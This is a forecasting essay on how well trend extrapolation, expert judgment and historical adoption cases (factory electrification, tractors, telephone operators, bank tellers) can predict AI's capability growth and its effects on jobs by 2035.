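METR's time-horizon data go back only to 2019, so nobody can yet check how well a nine-year extrapolation of them works. Many older technologies have longer records, so researchers can extend the trend from the early part of a record and compare it with the later part to see how quickly errors grow with lead time. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies.

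### Testing old trends against what happened

Farmer and Lafond started with yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, plastics, beer and milk. Many technologies become cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. On a logarithmic scale that is a straight line, so their model uses the logarithm of the cost:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock whose standard deviation is K. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Its most important feature is that shocks are permanent. If a shortage makes solar panels 10 percent more expensive this year, the model's cost forecast for every later year also rises by 10 percent. In the more common model, where costs scatter around a fixed line, a shock in one year has no effect on later years, so long-range errors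 come out much smaller.

To test the model, Farmer and Lafond pretended to be in some past year, estimated μ from the six most recent yearly costs, and forecast the years that followed. They did this for every possible starting year, which produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with lead time about as the model implies, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as its simplest version predicts, probably because shocks tend to come in runs, with one good year following another. A version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well. At lead times above 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast, but few technologies had records long enough to test this.

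Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies from their test because their full records showed no statistically significant improvement. Among these were crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity, which became more expensive. A forecaster in the past could not have known which technologies to drop. The results therefore show how far improving technologies depart from their trends, but they are weaker evidence that a given technology will keep improving.

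### What the error consists of

In the simplest version of the model, the variance of the forecast error is

K²(τ + τ²/m)

where τ is the lead time in years, m is the number of years of data, and K is the yearly noise. The standard error, which is the typical size of a miss, is the square root of this.

The first term, τ, comes from future shocks. Each year adds a new shock with variance K², so after τ years their total variance is τK². This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend exactly. The second term, τ²/m, comes from misjudging the slope. An estimate of the slope from m years of data has variance K²/m, and extending the line by τ years multiplies the slope error by τ and its variance by τ². The two terms are equal when the lead time is as long as the record, and at longer lead times most of the error comes from the slope.

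For AI time horizons, m is about 7. Nobody has a good estimate of K, so the next table assumes it is one doubling. In a typical year, the horizon would then be twice or half its trend value. The last two columns use METR's long-run doubling time of seven months.

| Lead time | Future shocks (τ) | Slope (τ²/m) | Standard error | Error as a factor, if K is one doubling | Expected growth | Growth divided by error |
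|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 0.14 | 1.07K | 2.1 | 1.7 doublings | 1.6 |
| 9 years | 9 | 11.6 | 4.5K | 23 | 15.4 doublings | 3.4 |
| 15 years | 15 | 32.1 | 6.9K | 117 | 25.7 doublings | 3.7 |

Farmer and Lafond's data provide a rough check on the assumed K. They found that technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier, and they fitted two curves to this relationship. For something that doubles every seven months, one curve gives a K of about 0.8 doublings and the other about 1.3. One doubling is therefore a reasonable guess, though their data cover costs rather than time horizons, and even DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in the data, improved more slowly than a doubling every seven months.

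The true errors are probably larger than the table shows. If squared errors for AI were also twice what the simple formula gives, the standard error at nine years would be 6.4 doublings, or a factor of about 85 instead of 23.

### When the direction is safe

Starting from 16 hours in March 2026, a seven-month doubling time gives a time horizon of about 350 work-years in March 2035. The range within one standard error runs from about 15 to about 8,200 work-years, so the projection gives almost no idea of how long the horizon will be. The upward direction is reliable, though, because the expected growth of 15.4 doublings is more than three times the standard error. Even two standard errors below the trend, the horizon would be roughly 1,300 hours, about 80 times the starting value.

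A forecast of direction is generally reliable when the expected change is large compared with its standard error. If errors follow a bell curve, the forecast direction will be right about 98 percent of the time when the expected change is twice its standard error, and about 84 percent of the time when the two are equal. When the expected change is very small relative to its standard error, the direction will be right only about half the time.

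Whether an expected change is enough does not depend on its size alone. The next table applies the simple formula to Farmer and Lafond's estimates for five technologies, with seven years of data and a lead time of nine years. K and the standard errors are in natural log units, where 0.1 is roughly 10 percent.

| Technology | Average yearly fall in cost | K | Expected fall over nine years | Standard error | Ratio | Chance that the cost falls |
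|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 0.24 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | over 99.9% |
| DNA sequencing | 57% | 0.83 | 7.6 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 98% |
| Milk (US) | 2% | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 2.0 | 98% |
| Solar panels | 10% | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 91% |
| Aluminum | 2% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.5 | 69% |

The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half each year and the price of milk by only 2 percent, but milk's price was so steady that a forecaster could be equally confident about the direction of both. Aluminum's price fell as fast as milk's but was four times as noisy, so a forecast that aluminum would be cheaper in nine years would have been only moderately reliable.

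The ratio also rises with lead time, which may seem surprising. It equals

(μ/K) / √(1/τ + 1/m)

taking μ as a positive number. As τ grows, 1/τ shrinks and the ratio increases. In the AI example it goes from 1.6 at one year to 3.4 at nine years. As long as the trend holds, a forecaster can therefore know the direction of a change over ten years better than over one year, while knowing its size much less well. There is a limit, since the ratio can never exceed (μ/K)√m, or about 4.5 in the AI example. That limit measures how clearly the past data show a trend in the first place. Waiting longer cannot make the direction more certain than that, but collecting more data can.

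Using 33 years of data, Farmer and Lafond estimated only about a 5 percent chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The simple formula, which ignores runs of good and bad years, would have put that chance between 1 and 2 percent, so allowing for such runs matters when forecasting the direction of a change as well as its size.

The same rule applies to claims about which of two quantities will be larger, with the expected gap between them replacing the expected change. Farmer and Lafond imagined a rival to solar panels that cost a third as much in 2013 and whose cost had no trend. Solar would have a 50% chance of being cheaper by about 2024, and a higher chance in every later year. They assumed that the two costs move independently, so their error variances add. If the same shocks hit both technologies, much of the error cancels and the ranking is more reliable.

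### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes that μ and K stay the same, but trends sometimes break. Farmer and Lafond point out that their data contain several clear breaks, so the errors they measured already include the effects of those breaks. Their results therefore cover ordinary breaks, but not necessarily reversals. For example, the cost of building coal plants fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. A forecaster in the late 1970s who extrapolated this long decline would have been wrong about the direction.

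There are signs that AI's growth rate has already changed. Projections to March 2035 using METR's long-run doubling time and its post-2023 doubling time are 9.7 doublings apart, more than twice the standard error of 4.5 doublings. Either K is larger than one doubling or progress has sped up in a way the model does not allow for, and seven years of data are too few to tell which. Automated AI research would be a larger change in trend than any in the historical data for milk or aluminum.

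A break can change the speed of a trend or reverse it, but only a reversal makes a claim about its direction false. A severe slowdown in AI would invalidate any estimate of how much AI will progress by 2035, but it would not reverse the progress, since developers can keep running old models. Most quantities can reverse more easily. The number of people in an occupation can grow for 20 years and then fall, so a high ratio calculated from its past gives less assurance that its direction will hold.

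A second extrapolation method would do little to guard against breaks in a trend. An experience curve predicts costs from total past production instead of the date, assuming that they fall by a fixed percentage each time that total doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared such curves with simple time trends and found that in the vast majority of cases the two methods' forecasts missed in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

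### Expert judgment up to 25 years ahead

A formula cannot predict a change of regime, but experts might, because they can consider things that are not in the data. There is little evidence on how well they do this over decades. Some of the best comes from Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988 and 1997 they asked a total of 47 forecasters for the probability that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which countries' borders would change. All the answers were known by 2022.

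They scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event that happened as 1 and one that did not as 0. A perfect score is 0, and always answering 50 percent gives 0.25. They also scored a naive model that always predicted no change.

| Average score (lower is better) | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
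| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "nothing changes" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "nothing changes" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Forecasters were less accurate the further ahead they predicted, but they still beat the naive model at 25 years. Specialists had an advantage in forecasting nuclear weapons but not borders, where errors grew 2.5 times as fast.

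If a probability above 50 percent counts as "yes", the nuclear specialists were right 96 percent of the time. That hit rate is misleading on its own, because answering "no" to everything would have been right more than 90 percent of the time. But the specialists did distinguish well between countries. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72 percent to the cases in which a country went nuclear and 9 percent to the others. This is closer to success at ranking than to success at estimating how much would change.

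The result gives little reason for optimism about forecasting AI. Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly, to give forecasters a fair chance, and they acknowledge that their samples were small and the period fairly calm. All the nuclear events in the data came from India, Pakistan and North Korea. AI capability changes quickly and has no comparable history of cases, so the study is more relevant to slow-moving matters, such as which professions will still require a license in 2035.

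### How often technology forecasts came true

Muehlhauser (2019), *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many are too vague to check. A forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A reader could count a chess computer as such a machine, or decide that none existed in 2000. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, and few studies compared the forecasts with a naive model, so a high score might only mean that the questions were easy. Muehlhauser also commissioned Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, which set out to check at least 400 forecasts, but found its results hard to learn from too.

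With those warnings, existing studies suggest that a forecast's success depends heavily on whether it has to get the date right. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked forecasts that named a year for a technological event. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the lead time on either side of that year, so a ten-year forecast could be off by three years. Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 to 39 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead met this standard, but only 14 percent of longer ones did, even though their window was wider.

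Fye and colleagues also found that quantitative methods best predicted when an event would happen, while experts best predicted whether it would happen. This gives some support to directional projections based on expert judgment. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, which fits the symmetrical errors in Farmer and Lafond's model.

Success rates are higher in some studies that ask only whether something happened by the end of the period. Kott and Perconti describe a study in which forecasters predicted in 1981 that nine developments in mental health care would occur within 30 years and nine would not. They were right about 13 of the 18. Coin tosses would do at least that well about one time in 20, so the result probably reflects skill, though the sample is very small.

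Kott and Perconti collected 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from works published between 1990 and 2000, including a novel by a US Army intelligence officer. Ten senior Army scientists judged the forecasts, and overall accuracy was "quite high". But the standard was generous, because a forecast counted as entirely true if any technologically developed country had a fully tested prototype, sold the system commercially or used it experimentally. Kott and Perconti also removed qualifications such as "if sufficient progress is made". Their result supports the idea that experts can foresee what will become possible, but it does not show that they can foresee what armies will use. The difference between what is possible and what is used matters even more for AI at work.

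Accuracy also depends heavily on the subject. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. According to *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues also found forecasts about computers and robots more accurate than others, but could not explain the difference from their data. The ratio of change to error may explain it. Transistors have the highest ratio of the five technologies in the earlier table, so anyone who assumed that computing would keep getting much cheaper had a good chance of being right about what would follow.

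### AI forecasts that were too low, and some that were too early

The record of AI forecasts is short, and much of it underestimates progress. In January 2026, the best measured 50 percent time horizon was about five hours. Cotra forecast that it would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below about 40. By February, a new model had reached an estimated 12 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours.

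The horizon of about 40 hours reported in November is only roughly comparable, but it suggests that the first forecast was too low and the correction too high. Nobody following the field doubted the direction, and neither miss was unusual when measured in doublings. The first forecast was about 0.7 doublings too low, which is within the formula's one-year standard error of 1.07 doublings, and 100 hours would be about 1.3 doublings too high.

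Errors about which tasks AI will learn have been more serious than errors about speed. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an Epoch AI essay, describes several failed theories of what computers cannot do. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne argued that computers could perform only tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Deep learning, in which a system learns from examples, soon proved this wrong. Later in the decade, economists described AI as a prediction machine because the leading systems then sorted images and estimated probabilities. Systems that write text and software followed. A 2016 *Harvard Business Review* table of AI's abilities did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, all of which were central by 2025.

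Erdil concludes that extrapolation works reasonably well for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but badly for tasks it cannot yet do at all. A score that has stayed near zero has no trend to extend, so extrapolation cannot predict when it will start to rise. For such tasks Erdil prefers to reason from the resources a task should require, using the human brain as proof that a certain amount of computation and data is enough. This avoids treating today's limits as permanent, but it depends on guessing how hard it will be to find the right algorithms, and Erdil's own estimate spreads that guess evenly over at least 15 powers of ten. The method therefore gives good reason to distrust a claim that AI will still be unable to do something in 2035, but it is a poor way to predict when AI will be able to do it.

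AI systems also tend to forecast progress too late. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked six models when particular scientific advances would appear. Each model's dates were too late on average, by 5 to 36 months. The choice of questions may explain part of this, since every advance in the set had appeared by March 2026, so no model could be penalized for predicting an advance that never came. The same caution applies to lists of human underestimates, because people are more likely to remember a barrier that was overcome than one that remained.

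Self-driving cars are the best-known case of the opposite error. Forecasts made from 2015 to 2020 that self-driving would be "solved by 2020" were badly wrong, according to Futuro Network's *Technology Predictions* (2025). The direction was right, since driverless taxis now carry passengers in some cities, but anyone who left truck driving in 2016 because of the predicted date acted far too soon.

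One reason for such errors is that a demonstration requires much less reliability than unsupervised use. The curve METR fits to its results can be used to illustrate the resulting delay. If k, which sets how sharply success falls with task length, is 1, then a model with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours reaches 99 percent reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes. At a seven-month doubling time, the 99 percent horizon would take almost four years to reach 16 hours, and the 99.99 percent horizon nearly eight. METR's data are too sparse to support the curve at such high success rates, so these delays are only illustrative. But with delays this long, a forecast for 2035 could be right about what AI can usually do and still be nearly eight years too early about what people can trust it to do alone.

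## How long did earlier technologies take to change work?

Once a technology works reliably, employers often take decades to buy it, learn to use it and rearrange jobs around it. Electric motors were driving factory machinery by the mid-1880s, but productivity in American manufacturing didn't surge until the 1920s. If AI took as long, most of its effect on work would come after 2041, however capable it had become by then.

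Whether AI will take that long depends on what caused the earlier delays. Researchers have closely studied electric power in factories, tractors on farms, automatic telephone switching, and cash machines in banks, but they do not all identify the same cause.

### Electric power in American factories

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. According to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*, electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1900. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used them, they supplied about 78 percent. Devine (1983) calls this shift perhaps the most rapid and complete transition in energy use.

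The economic historian Paul David made the case famous in 1990 with *The Dynamo and the Computer*, when economists were wondering why computers had done so little for productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) gives a fuller account. Power from central stations became much cheaper only after about 1914. Owners also had little reason to scrap factories that still worked, both before then and for some time afterward. Many added electric motors to the old system, each turning a section of shafting for a group of machines. This "group drive" saved some energy but left the factory much as it was.

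The larger gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-story building, with machines placed in the order materials passed through them. One department could change its layout without stopping the rest. Firms mostly made this switch when they built new plants in the 1920s. For about three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percent a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it, but from 1919 to 1929 it grew more than 5 percent a year faster. Productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

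Higher wages were also a common cause. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s the hourly wage of industrial workers, relative to prices, was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade before. Employers who pay more for labor have more reason to use it efficiently. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of these two largely independent developments. Nobody in 1900 could have predicted its timing from the properties of electric motors alone.

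In *Powering Up Productivity*, Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues (2020) use records of manufacturing in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940 to challenge the idea that productivity gains from electricity had to be slow. Early on, sending electricity over long distances was too expensive or impossible, so factories near hydroelectric plants had cheap power that others lacked. If electricity raised productivity quickly, then near those plants, industries that used a lot of energy should have pulled ahead of other industries by more than they did elsewhere.

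They had already begun to do so by 1900. By 1920, being within 70 kilometers of a hydroelectric plant had added about 10 percent to the productivity growth of an energy-intensive industry compared with a less intensive one. Firms also reorganized within about ten years. When Fiszbein and colleagues compared industries without accounting for location, they found the familiar long lag. Part of the national delay therefore came from averaging places where electricity raised productivity quickly with places where it had not yet raised it. Cheap energy itself may explain part of their result, but the result is hard to reconcile with the view that factory owners needed 30 years to learn how to use electric motors.

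The studies agree that electricity raised productivity but disagree about how it affected workers. Fiszbein and colleagues find that it created more jobs than it destroyed, though the new jobs paid less on balance, and workers' share of output fell at first. Employment grew in local industries made up of small firms but not in those with large firms, possibly because large firms faced less competition and kept more of the savings as profit. In *Gains from factory electrification*, Damron compared individual manufacturers in North Carolina from 1905 to 1926 and found higher average wages at those that electrified, with mixed effects on workers overall. A forecaster in 1900 could have been confident that factory productivity would rise, but had no good basis for predicting whether factory pay would rise or fall.

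### Tractors on American farms

American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors replaced most of them, but slowly until about 1940. The slow start puzzled economists, because a tractor cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s. By one estimate, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not.

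Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, argue that the farmers were right to wait. Their model leaves out the usual explanations for slow adoption, such as the time needed to learn or difficulty borrowing. Each year, farmers choose the cheapest mix of tractors, horses, labor and land. Using actual wages, prices and machine quality from 1910 to 1960, the model produces a slow start and then a rapid rise in tractor use, much like what happened.

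In the model, tractors spread slowly because early machines were poor and labor was cheap. An index of tractor quality based on the machines' features more than doubled between 1920 and 1955. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, fell by half in the next four years, and doubled between 1940 and 1950. Working with horses took more labor, so it became uneconomic only when wages rose. With wages held at their 1910 level, the model has about 30 percent too few tractors in the late 1950s, and the shortfall is much larger when quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

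The model's fit is less impressive for 1910 and 1960 than for the years between, because Manuelli and Seshadri chose its parameters to match the data for those two years. They also take the improvement in tractors as given, so they explain why farmers waited for better machines but not why better machines took so long. Even so, their explanation is very different from David's. If tractors spread slowly because they were not yet good enough, a technology that improves faster should spread faster.

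Gross adds in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that early tractors were useful only for certain crops and field operations. Farmers adopted them quickly for those uses, but overall adoption was limited until manufacturers made more general machines. A national adoption curve can therefore hide fast adoption for a few uses and almost none for the rest.

The hours people worked on farms stayed about constant from 1910 to 1930, then fell 76 percent by 1970. A 1920 projection that tractors would reduce farm work would have been wrong about 1930 but right by a wide margin about 1960. Tractors caused only part of the decline, since rising wages also drew people away from farming and gave farmers a reason to buy tractors.

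### Telephone operators

Early telephone calls went through an operator, who connected two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Inventors developed automatic switching in the early 1890s, but AT&T, which ran most of the American network, long found it no better or cheaper than operators. As the network grew, the number of possible connections grew much faster, and manual switching became expensive in large cities. AT&T's engineers began recommending automatic equipment for those cities in 1917. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) reports that 32 percent of the company's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. The company converted the last ones in 1978.

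Changing a telephone exchange from manual to dial service took a few minutes, after two or three years of preparation that included regulatory approval, new telephone sets and new directories, so the technology itself did not need 60 years. The Great Depression slowed investment, and wartime limits on copper stopped it almost completely. Local managers also made their own decisions about when to change. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed to dial service in 1924, but Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not change until 1939.

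In each city the effect on operators was abrupt. After the change, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. The national total behaved quite differently:

| Year | Operators in the telephone industry | Share who were white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 72% |
| 1920 | 135,000 | 69% |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 59% |
| 1940 | 153,000 | 28% |

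Between 1920 and 1930, the number of telephone operators rose by 35 percent even though AT&T automated almost a third of its telephones, because people were making far more calls. There were still more operators in 1940 than in 1920. A forecaster who knew in 1920 exactly how quickly dial service would spread could still have wrongly predicted fewer operators 10 or even 20 years later.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed more than 27,000 operators over ten years, from one census to the next. This was difficult because most of the women changed their names when they married, so the researchers used family trees that genealogists had posted online. They compared operators in cities that automated with operators in cities that did not, and with other working women of similar age and background in the same neighborhoods.

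Operators whose city automated were less likely to be working a decade later, and those who were working were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations. Many operators would have left anyway, since turnover was as high as 40 percent a year, so automation mainly harmed women who would have made a career of the job.

Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. They were as likely to have jobs as young women elsewhere, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no significant drop in their wages. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed such workers before, and some took lower-paid work in restaurants. They did less well in manufacturing cities and during the Depression, when other employers were not hiring. The recovery depended on growing demand for women's work elsewhere, which automation does not guarantee. Automation hurt operators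 but did not hurt young women's employment overall, so a projection that does not specify which group it means could be scored as right or wrong.

### Bank tellers, and a direction that reversed

Bank tellers did not disappear after banks began installing automated teller machines (ATMs) in the 1970s, though many people expected them to. *Toil and Technology* (Bessen 2015) explains why. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004. Because branches had become cheaper to run, banks competing for customers opened 43 percent more of them in urban areas. Tellers also spent less of their time handling cash and more selling financial services.

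On these figures, the two effects nearly cancel. The average urban branch had 65 percent as many tellers, and there were 1.43 times as many branches, which leaves 93 percent of the original jobs. Bessen's evidence is therefore stronger support for the claim that ATMs did not eliminate tellers' jobs than for the common claim that ATMs increased them. The University of Michigan puts the number of tellers at just under 300,000 in 1970 and about 600,000 in 2010, but Fortune (2026) describes teller employment as broadly stable from 1980 to 2010. If both are right, most of the growth came before ATMs were widespread.

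Teller employment later fell. Brookings counted 472,000 tellers in 2018, over 10 percent more than in 2000, and cited the job as one that had survived both ATMs and smartphones. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers*, updated in August 2026, gives 339,200 for 2025. The counts may come from different surveys, but a 28 percent difference over seven years is too large to be due to method alone. The bureau projects that employment will fall another 13 percent by 2035.

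Teller jobs had been protected by banks opening branches, but customers who deposit checks by phone visit branches less, and banks have been closing them. The bureau also expects newer machines and video kiosks to reduce the number of tellers in each branch.

In 2010, a forecaster could have cited 30 years of experience with ATMs to project that tellers' jobs would hold steady until 2025. The projection would have been wrong, even if the forecaster understood ATMs correctly, because a second technology removed the condition on which the ATMs' effect depended. This can happen within 7 to 15 years, and forecasters can miss it even if they correctly explain the first technology's past effect.

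### How long adoption usually takes

Economists often measure the speed of adoption by the time a technology takes to go from 10 percent to 90 percent of its eventual users. Manuelli and Seshadri collect several estimates. The last column of the next table applies them to a technology that reaches 10 percent in 2026, assuming its adoption follows a symmetrical S-curve and eventually reaches everyone.

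| Technology | Years from 10% to 90% | Share of users in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid corn | 4 to 12 | 75% to nearly 100% |
| Average of 21 innovations | 15 | 61% |
| Most of a set of 265 innovations | 15 to 30 | 29% to 61% |
| Diesel locomotives | 25 | 35% |
| Steam locomotives | 54 | 19% |

Every row shows more users in 2035 than in 2026, but the 2035 share ranges from about a fifth to nearly everyone. For most technologies, the transition would still be under way in 2035, so the share would depend heavily on the year it was measured.

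Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, using 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. The average was 45 years, but the time varied widely, and newer technologies arrived sooner than older ones. This average is not an estimate of how long AI will take to change work, because it includes many countries that were poor or isolated when a technology appeared and excludes the time after use begins.

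Comin and Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, but falling further behind in how intensively they used them. So the earlier arrival of a technology is not evidence that it will be widely used sooner. AI systems reached most countries within months of their release, which is exceptionally fast, but how intensively countries will use them is still an open question.

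### Will AI spread faster?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the economy over decades. They accept that AI methods may improve quickly, but say that developers still have to turn those methods into useful products, people have to adopt the products, and organizations have to change their procedures, rules and division of labor. They think adoption and organizational change are limited by how fast people and institutions can adapt, as they were with electricity. In fields where errors are dangerous, such as medicine, they expect regulation and caution to slow adoption further.

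Critics reply that AI could change work faster than electricity did. Employers need little new equipment to start using it, and more than a billion people already use it. Unlike an electric motor, AI can also help with its own adoption, for example by writing the software that connects it to a company's records.

The first reply is strong if earlier delays came mainly from the cost of equipment. Factory owners had to abandon usable buildings, while an insurer that wants to handle claims differently can keep its offices. But group drive was also easy to adopt, and it produced little of the gain. Cheap access to AI could likewise produce little of the gain if companies add AI to each existing step of a process without redesigning the process.

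Tractors offer a better argument for fast adoption than electricity does. If farmers waited mainly because the machines were poor, then the pace of adoption depends on the pace of improvement, and AI has improved far faster than tractors did. Companies that made little use of AI in 2025 were then often responding sensibly to what it could do for them at the time. In Naam's comparison, AI systems handled much shorter tasks in employees' real work at OpenAI and Google than they did on METR's tasks, which fits this explanation. But their performance on real work also improved more slowly, which gives some reason to doubt the pace.

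The argument that AI will help with its own adoption applies to some causes of delay more than others. A telephone exchange needed two or three years to prepare for dial service. AI could have drawn up the new numbering plan and directory in an afternoon, but it could not have granted regulatory approval or persuaded Lowell's managers to switch to dial when Lawrence's did. How much time AI saves would depend on which steps take longest, which surely differs between a software company and a hospital.

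### Trying AI and reorganizing work around it

Survey figures for AI use vary widely because the questions differ. In a Gallup survey in the third quarter of 2025, 45 percent of American employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 10 percent used it daily. In August 2025, just under 10 percent of firms told the US Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, up from less than 4 percent two years earlier. McKinsey, a consulting firm, reported in November 2025 that 88 percent of the organizations in its global survey regularly used AI in at least one part of the business.

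These three figures can all be true. The Census Bureau counts a two-person plumbing firm the same as a large bank, while a large organization meets McKinsey's test if one department uses AI regularly. None of the figures measures how much work AI does. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2024 survey which found that about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

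The most useful measure for the question of jobs is how many organizations have changed the way they work. In another McKinsey survey, published in March 2025, 21 percent of respondents whose organizations used generative AI said their organizations had fundamentally redesigned at least some workflows. The figure is self-reported, and "some workflows" could mean very little. Still, it is far below the share using AI, as we would expect early in a transition like the one from steam.

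In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software developers and teachers, to official employment records. Workers who used AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time on average, but there was no detectable effect on their earnings or hours by the end of 2024. This is good evidence that rapid adoption of chatbots did not quickly change those jobs, but weak evidence about 2035, because the study came before AI agents that can carry out long tasks. A study of factories with group drive would likewise have been weak evidence about the effects of unit drive.

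By late 2026, the clearest example of reorganized work came from AI developers, above all Anthropic, where METR thought AI was probably the main reason progress had sped up. Like a factory next to a hydroelectric plant, Anthropic is unusually well placed. It has early access to the best systems, staff who understand them, and work that suits them. Its example makes it hard to argue that every organization needs decades to reorganize around AI, but it is weak evidence of how soon an ordinary employer will do so.

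### The order of events and the length of the lag

The historical cases are more useful for predicting the order of changes than their dates. Adoption began where the technology paid best, which meant large cities for dial telephones, places near cheap power for electric motors, and a few crops for tractors. For AI, this supports the prediction that employers will reorganize software development before work that depends more on physical presence or official approval. The cases also suggest that large effects will appear in particular places and occupations well before they appear in national totals, so a flat national total in 2030 would not show that AI was having no effect.

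All four technologies changed work only after a substantial lag, so it is safe to assume some lag for AI, but not a particular length. The causes of the earlier lags included old buildings, poor machines, low wages, a depression and a copper shortage, and there is no reason to expect the same mixture again. Averaging the lags would combine delays that had different causes.

Famous cases are also a selected sample. People study electricity and tractors because both transformed whole industries, so the sample leaves out technologies that stalled or disappeared. Feigenbaum and Gross chose telephone operators partly because technologies rarely displace a major occupation so abruptly. Bessen used tellers to show that automation need not destroy jobs, but someone looking for the opposite lesson could have chosen farm workers. Even the set of 265 innovations probably leans toward successes, because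 the time a technology took to reach 90 percent of its users can be measured only if it found users.

A technology can spread quickly at first and still stop well short of full adoption, as nuclear power did in the United States. According to Manuelli and Seshadri, it produced less than 4 percent of the country's electricity in 1971, 11 percent in 1980 and about 20 percent in 1990. Someone fitting an S-curve in 1980 could easily have projected that it would supply most of the country's electricity within a few decades. Then oil became cheaper, storing waste was costly for operators, and the share stayed at about 20 percent.

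## How does a change in capability become a change in jobs?

A job is a set of tasks, and AI changes employment by changing how much human work those tasks take. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* gives the example of a nurse. AI could order the ward's supplies by itself and help draft discharge instructions, but it cannot bathe a patient. The nurse may gain new tasks, such as reviewing care plans proposed by AI. Whether hospitals employ more or fewer nurses also depends on the cost of using AI, how many hospitals adopt it, whether cheaper care leads people to seek more of it, and how easily nurses can find other work.

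### From tasks to the number of workers

Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) quantify these steps for the United States in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of Anthropic. They estimate from records of how people used Claude at work in late 2025 that AI already affects about 14 percent of the economy's tasks, weighted by pay. Almost all of these tasks are in management, professional, sales and office occupations. The estimate leaves out tasks that AI could do but people rarely gave it, so it is lower than a measure of exposure would be.

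A task that AI can do is not always worth automating. Suppose a clerk who costs $40 an hour checks ten invoices an hour, or $4 each. An AI system might check an invoice for $1, but if the clerk then needs five minutes to verify the result, the total rises to $4.33 and the employer loses money. If verification takes two minutes, the total is $2.33 and the employer saves $1.67 per invoice. In this example, reliability matters more than the price of AI, because even a free system would save only 67 cents per invoice if every result took five minutes to verify.

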